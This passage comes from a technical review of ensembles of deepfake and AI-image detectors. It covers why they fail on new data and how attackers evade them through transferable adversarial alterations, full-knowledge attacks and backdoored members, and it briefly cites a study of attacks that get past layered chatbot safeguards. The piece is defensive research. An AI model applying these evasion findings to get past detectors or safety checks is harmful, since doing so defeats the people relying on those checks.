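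GenD also did poorly on badly damaged images. On the competition's validation set, Wu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.74 for a released version of GenD, 0.87 for M5 alone and 0.92 for all of LOGER. LOGER's team had trained on the competition's own examples and added similar damage to other training images. On the videos of the 2020 Deepfake Detection Challenge, which neither team had trained on, LOGER had an AUC of 0.903 and the CLIP version of GenD had 0.871. But LOGER was trained on a far wider range of fakes, so this difference of about 0.03 may come as much from its training data as from having five members.

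### Three causes of failure

An ensemble that did well in development can do worse on new data because the combiner overfitted, the members' errors became more alike, or all the members miss the new inputs. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it helps to know which one caused the drop.

An overfitted combiner has learned patterns that were due to chance. It does badly even on new examples similar to its training data, and a plain average of the same scores may beat it. In a mild case of this, the weights in the fourth-placed competition entry looked valuable on 100 images but turned out to be nearly worthless, although they did no harm. The remedies are more labelled examples, a simpler combiner or equal weights.

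A combiner can be bad without being overfitted in this sense. In round 6 of TrojAI, LASSO fitted at most eight numbers (seven weights and a constant) to 480 test models. For models that predict probabilities, a standard approximation is that loss on new data of the same kind should rise by the number of fitted values divided by the number of examples, which is 0.017 here. LASSO's fitting method does not exactly match the approximation's assumptions, but its loss rose by 0.177, ten times as much. Extreme outputs, or member detectors tuned to the test models, are more plausible explanations than weights fitted to chance patterns.

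Changes in error correlation can hurt an ensemble even if no member gets worse. In the earlier example of three detectors that each miss 20% of fakes, a majority vote misses 10.4% if their errors are independent but 18.5% if they tend to miss the same hard cases. Monitoring the members one at a time would not reveal this, so a team has to recalculate the error correlation on labelled new data, separately for fakes and genuine items.

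Studies rarely report error correlations on both old and new data, so there is little direct evidence of such changes. The TrojAI researchers published correlations between scores, and the average changed by at most 0.09 between the test and holdout models of any round. The largest change was a decrease in round 1, which the ensembles won. Wahab and colleagues' results are more suggestive, since averaging removed half of the ranking errors on one collection and a sixth on the other. But they did not measure error correlations, and weaker members could produce a similar pattern.

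The last cause is the hardest to fix. If no member's score separates the new fakes from genuine items, a combiner has no signal to use. The videos with fake sound in Khan and colleagues' test are a clear example, and extremely damaged images are another. In the face competition, Le-Phan and colleagues show a heavily blurred fake that all three of their detectors missed, and Wu and colleagues found that LOGER's misses typically involved heavy noise, severe blur, darkness or a loss of colour. WildAIGC-Bench includes 94 fakes that no visual detector caught, although general-purpose models recognised many of them. To catch such fakes, an ensemble needs new training data or a member that uses different evidence. If the image no longer contains any usable trace, the best response is to withhold a verdict.

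A team with labelled data can tell these causes apart by testing the ensemble on fresh examples of the familiar kind, then on the new data, and then on the new data again after refitting the combiner on part of it. The examples for refitting and for the last test must come from different sources.

| Cause | Fresh familiar data | New data | New data after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted combiner | Poor | Poor | Better, with enough labels |
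| Changed error correlations | Good | Poor | Usually somewhat better |
| Inputs that all members miss | Good | Poor | Still poor |

Refitting also corrects for changes in the scale of the scores, which can look like changes in correlation. To check for this, the team can recalibrate each member on the new data without changing the combiner's weights. If that restores most of the lost accuracy, the scales were the main problem. Singh and colleagues never refitted QUORUM's combiner on their screenshots, so it is unknown whether the combiner or its members failed there.

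## Attackers who know about the combination

Almost none of the tests so far used inputs made to defeat the ensemble. Their error rates are averages over the inputs tested, but an attacker doesn't have to submit a typical input. If two independent detectors each miss 20% of fakes, only 4% get past both. But someone who makes 100 different fakes has a 98% chance of getting at least one past both, and may need only one. Deliberately altering the fakes is worse, because it can cause shared misses that would almost never occur by accident.

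*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if an attack fools the members of a majority vote independently, the chance of fooling the vote falls exponentially with the number of members. It gives similar bounds for weakly correlated failures. The mathematics is much the same as for accidental errors, but independence is harder to defend as an assumption because an attacker who can examine all the members will look for inputs that fool many of them at once.

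### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker knows. For an ensemble, it matters whether the attacker knows one member, knows everything, or sees only the final verdict.

An attacker with a copy of one member can find inputs that fool it. Whether those inputs also fool the ensemble depends on the combiner and on how the other members respond. An attacker with all the members and the combiner can treat the ensemble as one large detector and search for inputs that fool its combined verdict. This is a realistic threat for an ensemble like QUORUM, since anyone can download its members.

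An attacker who can only query the ensemble must learn from its verdicts, much as TrojAI teams learned about hidden test models from their leaderboard scores. Fusion helps the defender because a single verdict doesn't reveal which detector flagged the submission. A yes or no also reveals less than a score, and limiting submissions slows the attacker's learning. But the attacker can practise on public detectors that resemble the hidden ones.

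Testing an ensemble against one kind of attacker gives little information about how it will do against another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) studies seven safeguards around a chatbot and distinguishes three rates, none of which determines the others: how often attacks on each member alone succeed, how often two members fail on the same input, and how often an attacker gets past the assembled system. Estimates of the third rate based on attacking members one at a time were too low in every comparison precise enough to tell. A team therefore has to test the whole ensemble against an attacker who is trying to get past all of it.

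### Why an alteration made for one detector fools others

An adversarial example is an input altered, often only slightly, to make a model misjudge it. It transfers if it also fools a model the attacker didn't use to make it. Transfer happens for much the same reasons that several detectors miss the same input by accident, because hiding a cue they all rely on hides it from all of them.

There is also a geometric reason. For very small changes to an image, a detector's score responds almost linearly, so each detector has one direction of change that lowers its score fastest. Let c be the cosine of the angle between two detectors' directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the detectors are equally sensitive, the smallest change that lowers both scores by a given amount is

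√(2 / (1 + c))

times as large as the change needed for one. That is 1 for identical directions, 1.41 for directions at right angles, and 2 when c is −0.5. With k detectors whose directions are all at right angles, the factor is √k, so nine of them only triple the size of the change.

*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a condition under which no small change to an input can lower every member's confidence at once. With two detectors, the condition holds only if the directions that lower their confidence fastest are exactly opposite. Two detectors of the same property are unlikely to meet it, because any small change that made a fake look more genuine to one would have to make it look less genuine to the other.

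### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences could combine into a strong one. The defences protected image classifiers by resisting or flagging altered images, and the attacker had full knowledge of them. The table gives the average size of the alteration the attacker needed to succeed, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes in pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. The first two defences were tested on images of handwritten digits and the last on small colour photographs, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

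| Combined defence | Compared with | Alteration without combining | Alteration with combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters that simplify the image | The stronger filter | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| A general classifier and many specialists | One ordinary classifier | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors of altered images | No detector | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The attacks on the first two defences succeeded on every image tested. The three detectors came from separate teams and worked under the "any" rule, so the attacker had to fool all of them. This took only slightly more alteration than fooling the strongest one alone. An alteration of 0.18, spread evenly over one of these photographs, changes each colour value by less than one step out of 255.

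He et al. suggest that the attacker's task was easier because adversarial images transferred between detectors. Images made to fool Gong et al.'s detector also fooled Feinman et al.'s 96% of the time. In the other direction, the rate was 21%. For other pairs it ranged from 18% to 92%, so how well an ensemble resists an attacker who knows one member can depend heavily on which member that is.

These results are old and come from tests of individually weak detectors on small images. Combining those detectors didn't produce a strong one, but the results leave open what happens when the individual detectors are better.

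### The RAID images

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, measured transfer between detectors of AI-generated images. They altered photographs and images from four generators, limiting how much each pixel value could change. They made some images to fool a single detector and others to fool six at once, then tested the latter on the seventh. The table gives AUC for four of the seven detectors, named after their lead authors, with a pixel limit of 16 out of 255. Ojha and Koutlis use the CLIP backbone, while Corvi and Wang are convolutional networks, an older design.

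| Images | Ojha | Koutlis | Corvi | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Altered to fool Ojha | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Altered to fool Koutlis | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Altered to fool Corvi | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Altered to fool Wang | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Altered to fool the other six | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

An attacker who knew only Ojha would barely affect Wang, and the reverse is nearly true, so an ensemble of the two has some protection against an attacker who has one of them. It has much less protection against an attacker who has a varied collection of other detectors. Images altered to fool six detectors at once also ruined the performance of the seventh, whatever its design.

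The AUCs near 0 overstate the danger in one respect, because Eddoubi and colleagues also altered the photographs to make them look generated, which is how the ranking could be reversed. An attacker who controls only the fakes would presumably do less damage. The changes at this limit are also measurable, and the team doesn't call them imperceptible. Still, random noise of the same maximum size lowered AUC by at most 16% on average, while the deliberate changes lowered it by 65% to 87%.

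The released data set has 216,000 images altered to fool all seven detectors. The team tested nine other detectors on its main part, and AUC fell for every one. At the same limit, AIDE's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.60 and OmniAID's from 0.78 to 0.15. OmniAID uses CLIP, as do three of the seven detectors, which may partly explain its larger drop. In a small test of commercial detectors on 50 generated pictures, Sightengine's recall fell from 66% to 0 and Hive's from 60% to 44%.

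JPEG recompression, a routine processing step, considerably reduced the attack's effect on the CLIP detectors but not on most of the others. The study scored each detector separately and never tested a fused verdict, so it doesn't show how often one altered image would fool several detectors at once.

### Transfer between 60 face detectors

RAID's detectors differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what causes attacks to transfer between them. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, covering every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They used two attack methods to alter 2,000 fake faces to fool each detector, then tested the altered images on all the others. An attack succeeded if a fake that the detector had caught now passed as authentic.

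The table gives the increase in success, in percentage points, when two detectors share a property and the comparison holds their other properties fixed.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type of network | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Varying only the backbone would therefore help most against AutoAttack, and much less against CW-EOT if all the detectors were still trained on the same images. CW-EOT also transferred better overall, with an average success rate of 19.5%, compared with 7.2% for AutoAttack.

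These averages assume the attacker picks one detector at random to practise on. If the attacker could instead choose the best altered version of each face from either method and any of the other 59 detectors, 96% of the fakes would pass. Leaving out detectors that share the target's backbone or all of its fake training images reduces this to 64%. Both figures are upper bounds, because the attacker would have to know which version works. An attacker with enough queries could find out, so limiting queries may protect an ensemble more than keeping its design secret.

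Like the RAID team, Mamede and colleagues attacked one target at a time. Their detectors were fairly weak on mixed fakes, with an average AUC of 0.75, and each came from a single training run.

### What combining can still achieve

An ensemble can force an attacker to fool more detectors at once, depending on the rule that combines their outputs. Suppose all three members would catch a fake, and an attacker alters it in a way that is certain to fool one of them. If the alteration also fools each of the others 20% of the time, independently, the fake gets past the "any" rule 4% of the time and past a majority vote 36% of the time. It always gets past the "all" rule. If the other two members always fail together, the fake gets past both the "any" rule and a majority vote 20% of the time.

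*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) gives conditions that guarantee an ensemble is robust on a given input. If an attacker has to fool every member, it is enough for one member to provably resist every permitted change to the input. With a majority vote, the guarantee requires more than half of the members to do so.

The advantage reverses if the attacker wants a false alarm, for example to discredit a genuine photograph. The attacker then needs to fool only one member under the "any" rule, but every member under the "all" rule.

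*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules on altered text messages. Its ensembles combined up to seven spam detectors that the researchers had trained. The table gives recall on ordinary spam, spam with extra spaces, and spam with lookalike letters from other alphabets.

| Rule | Ordinary spam | Extra spaces | Lookalike letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three | 99.7% | 96.7% | 83.4% |
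| Majority of three | 99.2% | 80.1% | 45.4% |
| All three | 90.8% | 43.4% | 18.4% |
| Any of seven | 99.7% | 96.9% | 85.0% |
| Majority of seven | 89.0% | 32.9% | 17.6% |

Going from three members to seven barely raised recall under the "any" rule but increased its false-positive rate from 2.9% to 11.4%. The majority vote got much worse, because none of the four added members caught more than 43% of any kind of altered spam.

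The language model BERT did better alone than any of these ensembles once it had been retrained on examples of every kind of alteration. It caught at least 94.6% of each kind, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. The ensemble was more useful against an alteration that BERT had not seen. A version of BERT retrained on only two other kinds caught 79.7% of the spam with lookalike letters, and adding two more detectors under the "any" rule raised this to 88.6%. Some of that gain may come from accepting more false alarms. The attacks were apparently not tuned to the ensembles, so an attacker who knew about the combination might do better.

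*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) cites one study of network intrusion detectors in which ensembles resisted attack better than single models, and another in which they did not.

Detectors that use different evidence are the most promising to add to a combination, because an alteration that hides one kind of evidence may leave another intact. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, combined a probe with a text classifier, but they compared pairs of detectors on recorded attack attempts, which could not adapt to each pair. In *D4* (2022), each detector uses a separate part of an image's frequency spectrum. This works only because signs of generation appear throughout the spectrum, and about 6% of it is enough for good detection. An attacker who knows the design can still spread the alteration over all the parts.

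Detectors with different components can still rely on the same evidence. Some detectors rebuild a picture with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores images, and judge the picture by how closely the copy matches it. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that alterations aimed at one autoencoder also worked against detectors that used two others. Combining detectors that use these three autoencoders would therefore add little protection.

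Combining detectors also lets a team withdraw one that attackers have learned to beat and keep the rest running. This works only if the others are good enough without it and don't fail for the same reason. QUORUM's three versions of AIDE all fail to return scores on certain images. An attacker can submit such images, so the rule for handling missing scores needs testing against attackers too.

### When an attacker controls one member

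An attacker might control a member outright, for instance by hiding a backdoor in a detector that the team downloads. The table shows the effect on the earlier example of three independent detectors, each with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Each cell gives the ensemble's recall, then its false-positive rate.

| Rule | No member compromised | One never flags | One always flags |
|---|---|---|---|
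| Any | 99.2% / 14.3% | 96% / 9.75% | 100% / 100% |
| Majority | 89.6% / 0.73% | 64% / 0.25% | 96% / 9.75% |
| All | 51.2% / 0.01% | 0% / 0% | 64% / 0.25% |

Under the "any" rule, one member can trigger an alarm on every input but can't block alarms from the others. The "all" rule lets one member block every alarm, though it can't raise one alone. A majority vote prevents a single member from triggering or blocking every alarm, but a member that never flags lowers recall to 64%, below that of one sound detector.

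If an ensemble flags an input when at least k of its n members do, an attacker who controls c members can force an alarm when c ≥ k and block every alarm when c > n − k. Preventing both requires at least 2c + 1 members, so it takes three to withstand one compromised member and five to withstand two.

Weighting the votes can remove this protection. In the earlier example of detectors with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the best weighted vote always follows the first detector, so an attacker who controls that detector's output also controls the ensemble's. Attackers can also target a model that sets the weights separately for each input. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) warns that such a model may give more weight to the detectors that are easier to fool.

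Rules that combine scores differ in how far one member can move the result. If one of three members always returns 0, the other two must average above 0.75 to bring the mean above 0.5. Adding log-odds is much riskier, because it would take about six members returning 0.99 to cancel one score of 10⁻¹². Keeping every score between 0.01 and 0.99 would limit a compromised member to the influence of any other confident member.

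If a backdoored detector misbehaves only when the attacker's trigger is present, the ensemble's measured error rates will look normal. Logging each detector's output would help, since the compromised one would repeatedly disagree with the rest on the attacker's inputs. But a sound detector that catches what all the others miss produces the same pattern, so someone still has to check the inputs.
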